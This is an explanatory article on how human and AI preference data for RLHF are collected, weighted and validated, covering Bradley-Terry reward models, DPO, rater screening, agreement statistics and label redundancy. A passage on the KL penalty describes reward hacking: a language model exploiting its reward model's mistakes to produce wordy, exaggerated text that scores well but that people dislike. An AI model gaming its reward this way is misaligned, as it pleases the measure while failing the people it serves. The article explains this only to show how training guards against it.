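# How human preference data for training AI models is collected, weighted and validated

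## How rated comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI language models on people's judgments of their output. A person reads a prompt and two responses to it and picks the better response. Developers collect thousands of these choices, fit a statistical model that predicts them, and then adjust the language model to produce responses that the statistical model scores highly. Researchers first used the method in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI applied it in 2022 to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they carry it out.

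Developers need preference data because of how language models start out. A new model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which makes it good at continuing documents, including bad ones. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example answers written by people. These answers are slow and expensive to produce, and qualities like tone or tact have no single correct answer to write down. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The person who judges the answers is a rater (many papers write "labeler" or "annotator"), and a comparison is a prompt with two responses, from which a rater picks the better one.

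### Collecting the comparisons

InstructGPT is one of the better documented cases. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors. Customers had typed most of the prompts into OpenAI's test interface, and the contractors wrote the rest. The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3. They then ranked four to nine machine-written responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each ranked prompt produced between 6 and 36 comparisons.

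*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example of a single comparison. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer, but the choice alone does not show whether that was because of the correct name, the caveat or the greater length. Some early projects had raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale but, as Lambert notes, reduced it to a win or loss for training, which discarded how strong the preference was. A preference also means only that the rater judged one response better than the other, and both may be wrong.

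Preference data also become less useful as the model changes. Models differ in how they phrase and organize their responses, so comparisons work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Developers who train in several rounds therefore keep collecting new comparisons from raters.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into numbers, developers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

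P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73, which means people would pick A about 73 times in 100. With a gap of 0 they would pick A 50 times in 100, and with a gap of 3, about 95 times.

The scores come from a reward model. This is usually a copy of a language model in which developers have replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters actually made become as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising this loss:

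Loss = −Σ log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

The total loss is the sum over all comparisons. In the example, a rater who picks A adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss, while a rater who picks B adds 1.31. If 73 of 100 people pick A, the total is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1. If all 100 pick A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and only the other comparisons and the limits of training keep the gap finite. The same is true when only one person judges a comparison. The reward model can then learn the 73% only from people's choices on similar pairs elsewhere in the data.

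Add 10 to both scores and nothing changes, because the gap is still 1. Comparisons can thus fix differences between scores but never their level. The freedom is wider than it first looks, since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. One can add a different constant for every prompt x:

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states a lemma that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. So a score of 4 for an answer to a medical question and 2 for a poem would not show that the medical answer is better. The zero point is also arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set theirs by shifting the scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged 0.

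The size of the gap between two responses' scores reflects how predictably people choose one over the other, not how much the choice matters. A spelling mistake that every rater notices produces a wide gap. If raters split evenly over two answers about the dose of a medicine, there is no gap, even if one of the doses is dangerous.

### Training towards higher scores

The next step is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The language model receives a prompt and produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored well. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way on 31,000 prompts without any further human labels. It used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update changes the model.

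Left alone, this process would also reward the language model for finding the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the starting model. They maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x under the model in training, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions lie apart, and β sets the price per unit of it.

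The ideal solution to this problem has a simple form. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that everything sums to one. Say the starting model produces A and B equally often, and A scores higher by 1. With β at 0.5, the ideal trained model produces A about seven times as often as B. With β at 0.1 it produces A about 22,000 times as often. A lead that 27 raters in 100 would have disputed has become a near certainty. This is easy to miss, because the reward model may have described the disagreement quite accurately and the optimisation removes it anyway. (The arbitrary constant for each prompt does no harm at this stage: it multiplies every response to that prompt equally and disappears in the rescaling.)

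The penalty on drift also helps keep the model's responses within the range that the reward model can score reliably. A reward model learns only from responses like those that raters compared, and its scores are least trustworthy for responses very different from them. Liu and colleagues write that when optimisation favours such responses anyway, it typically produces repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated text that scores well but that people dislike.

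### Doing without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same comparisons and skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It runs the ideal solution backwards. If the best model is the starting model reweighted by exp(r/β), then the score must equal β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the awkward part, because computing it would mean summing over every possible response. But Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two responses to one prompt, and there the term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can minimise directly on the language model:

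Loss = −Σ log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

Here σ(z) stands for 1/(1 + exp(−z)), as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model, and gives the most weight to comparisons that the model currently ranks wrongly. The original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, found DPO at least as good as PPO at summarization and simple dialogue. Neither method is always better. Liu and colleagues conclude from later theory that a separate reward model can make better use of scarce data and be more robust when the assumptions are wrong, while DPO is attractive when the language model itself can represent the preferences well. The choice changes little for the people who collect the data, because both methods use the same labels and inherit the same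 errors.

### Judgments from AI models

An AI model can also do the rating. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, an AI model uses a written list of principles to pick the better of two responses, and training then proceeds as it does with human ratings. Developers now use both kinds of judgment. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the document published with the model), Anthropic reported that it had trained the model with human and AI feedback. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the exact balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models.

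Price explains much of the shift to synthetic comparisons. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the price of a human comparison at about $1.30, and that of a synthetic one, which AI models both write and judge, at one to two cents. They spent equal sums on each kind and trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the helpfulness task, $1,000 bought 769 human comparisons or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones. At every matched budget, the synthetic data did at least as well. Most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results leveled off, while results from human data kept improving. At $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summarization.

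An AI judge also graded these results, so they call for some caution. To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summarization, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, less than either agreed with the judge. Samples of 50 are too small to establish much, but they give no sign that the judge's ratings differed greatly from the researchers'.

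The plateau is the more instructive finding. Banerjee and colleagues had their AI judge vote 32 times on every pair, with the answers in shuffled order, and took the majority. This averages out random variation in the judge's choices but does not remove consistent biases. AI judges tend to favour longer answers, answers from models similar to themselves, and whichever answer comes first, though shuffling addresses the last of these. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that mixing a few human labels into a large set of AI labels does not in general remove bias either. They instead have the AI judge also label the comparisons that humans labelled. They estimate the judge's bias from the average difference in loss between the AI and human labels on that small set, then subtract it from the loss on the large set. The correction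 treats the human labels as the truth, so careless human labelling would distort the loss across the whole large set.

Some recent methods do not use comparisons. In *MatrixReward* (2026), one AI model writes three to five criteria for each prompt, another judges responses against them, and its verdicts supply the reward. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. Liu and colleagues regard such checks as a complement to RLHF, because no program can verify helpfulness or tone.

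### What the loss leaves open

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists decisions that anyone who builds such a system has to take, among them how to select raters, how to validate their work and how to aggregate their judgments. Coyne adds that technical reports often justify these choices only partly, or not at all. Most of them become visible if one writes the loss with a weight w for each comparison i:

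Loss = −Σ w_i log σ( r(chosen_i) − r(rejected_i) )

Each term is correct only if the response labeled "chosen" was the better one. A wrong label swaps the two scores, so the term pushes the reward model in the wrong direction. OpenAI's screened and trained contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so a second rater would often have produced a different term. The reliability of the labels depends on who the raters are, how many of them judge each comparison, and how the developer handles disagreements.

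Developers weight comparisons even when they don't think about it. Most published formulas leave out the weight w, which sets it to 1 and gives each kind of situation influence in proportion to its share of the data. In OpenAI's comparison data, 45.6% of the customer prompts asked for open-ended generation and 1.9% asked the model to extract information from a text, a ratio of 24 to 1. Rankings can distort the balance further, because if every pair counts once, a prompt with nine ranked responses has six times the influence of a prompt with four. Ouyang and colleagues divided by the number of pairs because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the pairs together, but this also changed the weighting, so that each prompt counted equally. Neither how common a kind of prompt is nor how many pairs a prompt has depends on how much harm a bad answer would cause.

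The formula also doesn't measure the quality of the finished model. A low loss on new comparisons means that the reward model predicts raters' preferences well on responses like those in the data, but the language model then produces different ones. OpenAI's main check in 2022 was to have raters compare outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. A developer who wants to base a release on such a figure has to decide beforehand how high it must be and how many comparisons it must be based on.

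## Recruiting raters and checking their judgments

An early OpenAI summarization project produced summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor, because they and the raters understood the task differently. The raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, so the model learned to copy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem when they trained models to summarize Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes in unusual detail how they recruited and supervised the people who compared the summaries.

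### Screening, instructions and feedback

OpenAI's researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. They recruited this group through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies. Each recruit went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, the recruit learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid raters by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one reason to rush.

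The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. They gave no fixed rule for trading one quality against another. The researchers expected raters to learn how to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback.

Before comparing two summaries of a post, a rater read them without seeing the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might overlook. The rater then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

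Most comparisons went to a single rater, but 10 to 20% of each rater's questions came from a pool shared with other raters. The researchers used the overlap to get a rough measure of quality and showed raters the cases they had disagreed on. They also rated some comparisons themselves, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers.

Raters' standards can also drift over months of work. To catch this, Stiennon and colleagues included in most batches some comparisons between text from the same early model and text from the people who had written the posts. A change in how often raters preferred one source would have suggested that the raters had changed, but the figure stayed roughly constant. Such a check is hard to run afterwards because, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), preference datasets do not reliably identify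 the raters and usually contain no direct measure of their state or of what they had seen before.

### Recruiting specialists

In recent projects, raters judge much harder material than Reddit summaries. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the chip company NVIDIA collected just over 40,000 comparisons. Its contractors recruited people with relevant degrees for science questions, software engineers for code, and fluent speakers for prompts in 13 languages. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, compared with about 40 for InstructGPT.

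Three to five people independently judged each comparison, and each wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could search the web to check facts but could not use AI tools. The instructions varied by subject. For code, for example, raters had to consider whether the program contained enough explanatory comments.

AI judges now receive similar guidelines. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave AI models the guideline written for its human raters, without the sentences about using AI, and added up to eight labelled examples.

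Commercial contracts allow less of the close supervision used in 2020. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting about six weeks, with weekly data deliveries. The buyer and vendor use the first weeks to calibrate, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. A small contract costs about $500,000. Few outsiders can check how well this works because, Lambert writes, as of 2026 no open model has been released with all its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

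### The form of the question

The simplest method is to have raters choose between two responses. Graded scales also record how strong the preference is. A five-point scale allows a tie, while a scale with an even number of points forces a choice. NVIDIA used a six-point scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and also let raters reject both as invalid. Raters can also rank several responses, as they did for InstructGPT, or score each response separately.

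Raters do not all interpret the steps on a graded scale the same way. In NVIDIA's data, raters from one vendor mostly called a response "better", while another vendor's raters gave many more ratings near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, or that the second group had easier prompts.

Many developers prefer to have raters compare responses rather than score them separately because they expect comparisons to be more consistent. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. Two students judged each pair, and each student did so twice at different times, once by scoring both responses from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between them. The two students gave the same answer (one response, the other,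 or no preference) 59% of the time when they chose directly, and 54% of the time when the researchers worked out their preferences from the scores.

When the question changed, a student's own two answers matched only 60% of the time, so students disagreed with themselves about as often as they disagreed with each other. Only about a quarter of the pairs that were highly contested in one format were also highly contested in the other. A developer who discards "ambiguous" comparisons may therefore be discarding pairs that raters would have disputed less under a different question. The students' instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so trained raters might well be more consistent.

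### Questions with known answers

To find careless raters, developers mix in questions with clear correct answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists these hidden questions among the standard checks, along with measures of agreement. When quality is too low, developers commonly retrain the raters or filter out the poor data. But many preference questions have no correct answer, and those that do are often easy, so passing these checks shows that a rater was paying attention, not that they have good judgment on close calls.

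*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of harmful AI-generated images, gave each rater five prompts and images that were completely harmless. It marked 20 raters as low quality based on this check and a minimum number of completed ratings. It also flagged people for inconsistent answers or suspicious timing, such as spending under 10 to 15 seconds on most items with an occasional long pause. Because an unusual answer may be honest, a reviewer read each flagged person's submissions before deciding whether to discard them. The reviewer could keep the submissions if the rater had left thoughtful comments or there was a reasonable explanation for the inconsistencies.

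### Agreement rate and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters pick the same response. Some of that agreement is luck. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for it, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 73% of comparisons and each picks the left-hand response half the time. If they chose independently, both would pick left 25% of the time and both right 25% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46, which means their agreement is a little under halfway between chance and perfect.

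The correction for chance matters more when one answer is common. If two people each label 90% of responses harmless, they agree 82% of the time by chance. An agreement rate of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44, slightly lower than the kappa for 73% agreement on the balanced choice.

On graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues report 0.89, which looks far better than any result from 2020, but they calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgments of each comparison and dropping comparisons on which even those differed widely. Such filtering can raise kappa considerably. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's direct comparisons, excluding the most disputed pairs raised weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72 without any change in the judgments themselves.

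For the Reddit summaries, raters agreed with one another 72% of the time. On a subset of comparisons that researchers also judged, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If each comparison has one right answer and people make mistakes independently, 73% agreement means each person is right about 84% of the time. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the second fails whenever raters share a bias.

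Raters who all favour longer answers will agree with one another whether or not those answers are better. After Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, raters' preference for the models' summaries over human-written ones fell by about five points. Some of the preference for length may have been justified, because a longer summary can cover more of the post, but the agreement rate doesn't show how much. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether they had learned to notice real flaws in the summaries or merely settled on a common rule.

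### When a rating is not a preference

Raters may also have no preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer quite differently a few months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this work to preference data and distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but responds because the task requires it. The rater forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the context. A measurement artifact comes from a confusing task or careless reading. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, though even this may not be fully settled.

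A single answer does not reveal which kind it is, so they propose four tests of consistency:

- Temporal: the rater judges the same item again later. Unstable answers suggest non-attitudes.
- Framing: the rater judges an item with the same meaning in different words. Large changes suggest constructed preferences.
- Order: the rater sees the same two responses in reverse order. A changed choice suggests that the rater is taking shortcuts.
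- Cross-item: the rater answers several questions about the same value, and the researchers check whether the answers fit together.

None of these checks would catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", because that rater's judgments are consistent even though they measure the wrong thing. Finding such cases takes interviews or statistical comparisons between groups of raters.

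Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and some scored an identical exchange more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person's scores for an exchange differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the response "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions describe only answers selected for inconsistency, and they depend on the researchers' view of which exchanges a person could have a preference about.

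In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs are too few to tell how common such large differences are on other subjects.

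The most consequential result comes from a different measure, which tracks how consistently each rater scored similar prompts. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the rest. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did.

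The choice of which raters to keep can change a dataset's judgments of harm, and in this case it mostly made them stricter. It is less clear that the stricter judgments are better, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a rater who carefully separates the mild from the severe will also produce widely spread scores. Dividing by the rater's usual spread only partly corrects for this.

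The result also cannot be applied directly to the comparisons used in RLHF, because the PluriHarms raters scored single prompts and never chose between two responses. Someone who scores two responses at 80 and 60 one day and at 60 and 40 the next has moved by 20 points but would pick the same winner both times. Clear differences in quality probably produce stable choices, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. Even an unstable choice can be informative. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a reward model can reasonably learn a weak preference for A. Unstable choices are a bigger problem when they depend on wording or order, or when the rater has no underlying preference.

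The researchers note that it remains untested whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. In the closest evidence, Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding raters with poor agreement did not make their reward model more accurate, and that even low-confidence judgments were worth keeping. Screening recruits for consistency would also be hard, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in PluriHarms.

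Repeating some questions is a cheap way to check a rater's consistency on the actual comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. On a $5,000 job with 10,000 judgments, repeating 5% costs another $250. Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who answers at random but too few for fine distinctions, because a rater who would make the same choice 80% of the time could easily score 70% or 90%.

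### What the raters are for

All these checks assume some idea of what a good judgment is, and developers do not always agree on that. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, so that their decision counts because of whom they represent, as a legislature's does. Each role requires different people and a different idea of what counts as an error.

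| Role | Whom to hire | A suitable question | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to choose as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | A choice the designers would reject |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | A factually wrong answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | A misreading of what the community thinks |
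| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to produce this? | Carelessness, but not disagreement with the designers |

In its early projects, OpenAI mostly wanted raters to judge as its researchers would. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments", and the InstructGPT team generally wanted recruits who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. In 2022, Anthropic instead let its crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, though it banned a few whose work was very poor. Coyne interprets Anthropic's approach as an appeal to evidence. Jury learning, a method from the same year that models each rater separately, is closer to an appeal to authority because the developer decides which groups should determine the result and in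 what proportions.

The same fact about a group of raters can be unimportant for one role and a serious problem for another. Of 21 raters who answered a survey during the Reddit project, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. That hardly matters if their job was to reproduce the researchers' judgments, but it would undermine any claim that they spoke for the public. Hidden questions with answers chosen by the designers are suitable for checking raters who are meant to reproduce the researchers' judgments. Agreement statistics are suitable for checking those raters and raters who provide factual evidence. But if raters represent a population with divided views, their disagreement is part of the result, and dismissing those who disagree with the designers would defeat the purpose of hiring them.

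Developers often mix these roles without saying so. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but their instructions left it unclear whose standard applied. One rater might guess at company policy while another applies their own values. This ambiguity may explain some of the low agreement among raters in published datasets.

Coyne proposes splitting the task among different groups. Medical experts could check a dosage, a representative sample could judge what is offensive, company staff could set the tone, and a panel with real authority could decide how the model handles political controversies. Each group would need its own instructions and checks. Someone would still have to decide how to treat a response that does well on one standard and badly on another. Coyne leaves that question open but notes that a single reward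 score already implies a trade-off between the standards, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

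## How many raters should judge each comparison

Raters make mistakes on close calls however well a developer trains them. One remedy is rater redundancy, or having several people judge the same comparison, as Wang and colleagues did for NVIDIA. MultiPref, another public dataset, has four judgments of each comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref to test a way of training reward models, but kept only one randomly chosen judgment per comparison to imitate typical RLHF data collection.

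A fixed budget buys either many comparisons with one judgment each or fewer comparisons with several. The better choice depends partly on what the data are for. A reward model can average out mistakes across similar comparisons in its training data, so a wrong label has limited effect. A test has to give a similar result if it is run again.

### What two extra votes add

Suppose each rater picks the better response 72% of the time and raters make their mistakes independently. The majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

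0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.81

If each rater independently judges a comparison correctly 72% of the time, a majority vote of five would be correct 86% of the time. Two raters are no more accurate than one, because breaking their ties with a coin toss leaves the accuracy at 72%.

Stiennon and colleagues checked this on the part of their Reddit data that several raters had judged. Single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. This five-point gain is smaller than the nine points the formula predicts.

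Shared errors are one possible reason for the shortfall. Suppose raters are right 94% of the time on half the comparisons and can only guess on the other half. Their average is still 72%, but the majority of three is right only 74% of the time, because extra votes don't help when everyone is guessing. If some feature such as length misleads most raters, voting lowers accuracy. When each rater has a 30% chance of being right, the majority has a 22% chance. Difficulty did vary in the Reddit project, where agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

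The researchers' labels were also noisy. They agreed with one another 73% of the time, which implies an accuracy of about 84% if the researchers erred independently. Even a perfect label would then match a researcher's only 84% of the time. Raters who match the researchers 72% of the time would therefore be right about 82% of the time. A majority vote of three such raters would be right 92% of the time and match a researcher's label 78% of the time, close to the 77% that OpenAI observed.

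Noise in the researchers' labels could therefore explain nearly all of the shortfall, even if raters shared no errors. But these figures don't establish that raters erred independently. The 73% comes from a different subset of comparisons and has a margin of error of four points either way. The predicted 81% is accuracy and the observed 77% is agreement with fallible researchers, so the two are only roughly comparable. None of these figures would reveal a bias that raters and researchers shared.

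### More comparisons or better labels

Although the extra votes helped, Stiennon and colleagues usually bought one label per comparison so they could label as many comparisons as possible. A rough calculation supports this choice. A label can be written as +1 if the rater picks response A and −1 if the rater picks B. When A is better and raters are right with probability p, the label averages p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so errors shrink the signal from 1 to 2p − 1. The random noise in an average of N labels falls in proportion to 1/√N, so the ratio of signal to noise grows roughly as (2p − 1)√N. The square of this ratio, N(2p − 1)², roughly measures how much a reward model can learn from N comparisons.

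With 10,000 ratings to spend, the options compare as follows:

| Design | Comparisons | Label accuracy | N(2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater each | 10,000 | 72% | 1,936 |
| Three raters each, independent errors | 3,333 | 81% | 1,271 |
| Three raters each, gain that OpenAI observed | 3,333 | 77% | 972 |

For the same total number of labels, collecting one label per comparison is clearly better than collecting three. Using three labels means collecting two thirds fewer comparisons, and the majority vote would have to be right 88% of the time to make up for that loss.

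This treats ratings as the only cost. Suppose that preparing a comparison (finding a prompt and producing two responses) costs as much as c ratings. A budget of B ratings then buys B/(c + 1) comparisons with one rater or B/(c + 3) with three. Let g be the factor by which the extra votes raise (2p − 1)². Three raters are the better choice when

g × (c + 1) > c + 3, or c > (3 − g)/(g − 1)

If raters' errors are independent, g is 1.97, and using several raters per comparison becomes the better choice once preparing a comparison costs as much as about 1.1 ratings. With the gain that OpenAI observed, g is 1.51 and the threshold rises to about 3 ratings.

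The higher figure is the better estimate. The lower one treats 72% as the raters' accuracy, but 72% is their rate of agreement with researchers, who also make mistakes. If the raters' accuracy is corrected to 82% and their errors are independent, the break-even point is about 2. The estimate from the observed gain doesn't need this correction, because independent mistakes by the researchers shrink the signal from one vote and from three votes by the same factor, which cancels in g. That estimate is still imprecise, because OpenAI reported whole percentages and rounding alone could move the break-even point anywhere between about 2 and 4.

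Preparation rarely costs that much when a language model writes the responses. The human ratings behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair and cost $0.10 to $0.70. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents for a synthetic comparison, which would make c about 0.2 at most, even if a rating cost only ten cents. Preparation can cost more than a rating if a specialist has to write each prompt. A shortage of prompts can also favor more raters per comparison, because once a developer has used every real example of a rare situation, more raters may be the only thing left to buy. Long documents do not have this effect, because every additional rater has to read them.

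The calculation also assumes that mistakes are random and unrelated to the content of the responses, that the developer keeps only the majority choice and ignores whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1, and that each new comparison is as useful as the last. The third assumption is probably the weakest. The Skywork team added 12 million uncurated pairs to their initial set and saw almost no improvement. After curation, 290,000 pairs were enough to train a reward model with 8 billion parameters that beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Their curation involved AI judges and much else besides extra votes, so the result doesn't support triple labelling in particular, but it does suggest that N is a poor measure of a dataset when the extra comparisons are of low quality.

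### Judging raters who never overlap

When each item gets only one label, a developer can't find careless raters by checking whether people agree. *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) describes another way to find them for image classification. The method first trains a model on the raw labels, including the mistakes, then estimates each worker's accuracy by comparing their labels with the model's predictions. A careful worker will agree with the model more often than someone who answers at random, provided both have labelled enough images. The method uses these estimates to calculate how likely each possible label is to be correct, weights the training loss accordingly, and trains the model again, and two rounds were enough.

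They also proved a limit on the error of the resulting model. For a fixed total of ratings N, with r raters per image, the limit is proportional to

√(r/N) / (1 − 2β)

where β is the average weight that the method puts on the wrong label. Raising r lowers β but also reduces the number of images, much as in the calculation above. When all workers are equally accurate and there are two possible labels, one label per image gives the lowest limit if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

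That threshold is almost exactly the 82% estimated above for OpenAI's raters. At 72%, the limit would be lower with three raters than with one. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, and a design with a higher limit may still do better in practice. In the experiments, single labels were still the best choice when workers were much less accurate.

Khetan and colleagues simulated 100 workers, each with a 20% chance of always being right and an 80% chance of guessing at random among ten classes. With the total number of labels fixed, their new method did best when each label went to a different image. An older method, which estimates workers' skill from their agreement with one another, improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, because it could only assess workers on images that more than one of them had labeled. Single labels were also best in tests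 with 1.2 million simulated labels on ImageNet, a large image collection, and with 35,000 real crowd judgments of which objects appear in photographs.

Preference data are a harder case because a comparison may have no single correct answer, unlike the question of whether a photograph contains a dog. If most raters favour long answers, a reward model will learn to favour them too, and this method would then treat raters who disagree as less accurate. The method also requires a record of who gave each label, which preference datasets do not reliably include. The researchers assumed that unlabelled examples cost nothing, so their results do not apply when prompts are scarce or expensive. Earlier work they review found that the value of repeated labels depends on this cost, the workers' accuracy and how flexible the model is.

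### The precision of an average

In a test, a developer often wants an average, such as the share of judgments that favour a new model over an old one. Two things make this share vary from one test to the next. Another set of prompts might suit the new model better or worse, and other raters might have judged the same responses differently. Call the variance between prompts s_item² and the variance between ratings of the same prompt s_rater². If N prompts each receive K ratings from different people, the average for a single prompt has variance s_item² + s_rater²/K. Averaging over N independent prompts divides this by N:

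Variance = s_item²/N + s_rater²/(NK)

More prompts reduce both terms, while more raters per prompt reduce only the second. If ratings are the only cost, a fixed budget determines the total number of ratings, NK, so the second term is the same for every design. The first term is smallest when N is as large as possible, which means one rater per prompt.

With a cost c_item for each prompt and c_rating for each rating, the budget is N(c_item + K·c_rating). Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

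Best K = (s_rater/s_item) × √(c_item/c_rating)

For a test between two closely matched models, the agreement rate is enough to calculate the variances. Suppose the new model wins half of all judgments and two raters of the same prompt agree 72% of the time. The variance between ratings of the same prompt is then half the disagreement rate, or 0.14. The total variance is 0.25, so the variance between prompts is 0.11. A second rater becomes worthwhile once preparing a prompt costs about 1.6 times as much as a rating, and a third once it costs about 4.7 times as much.

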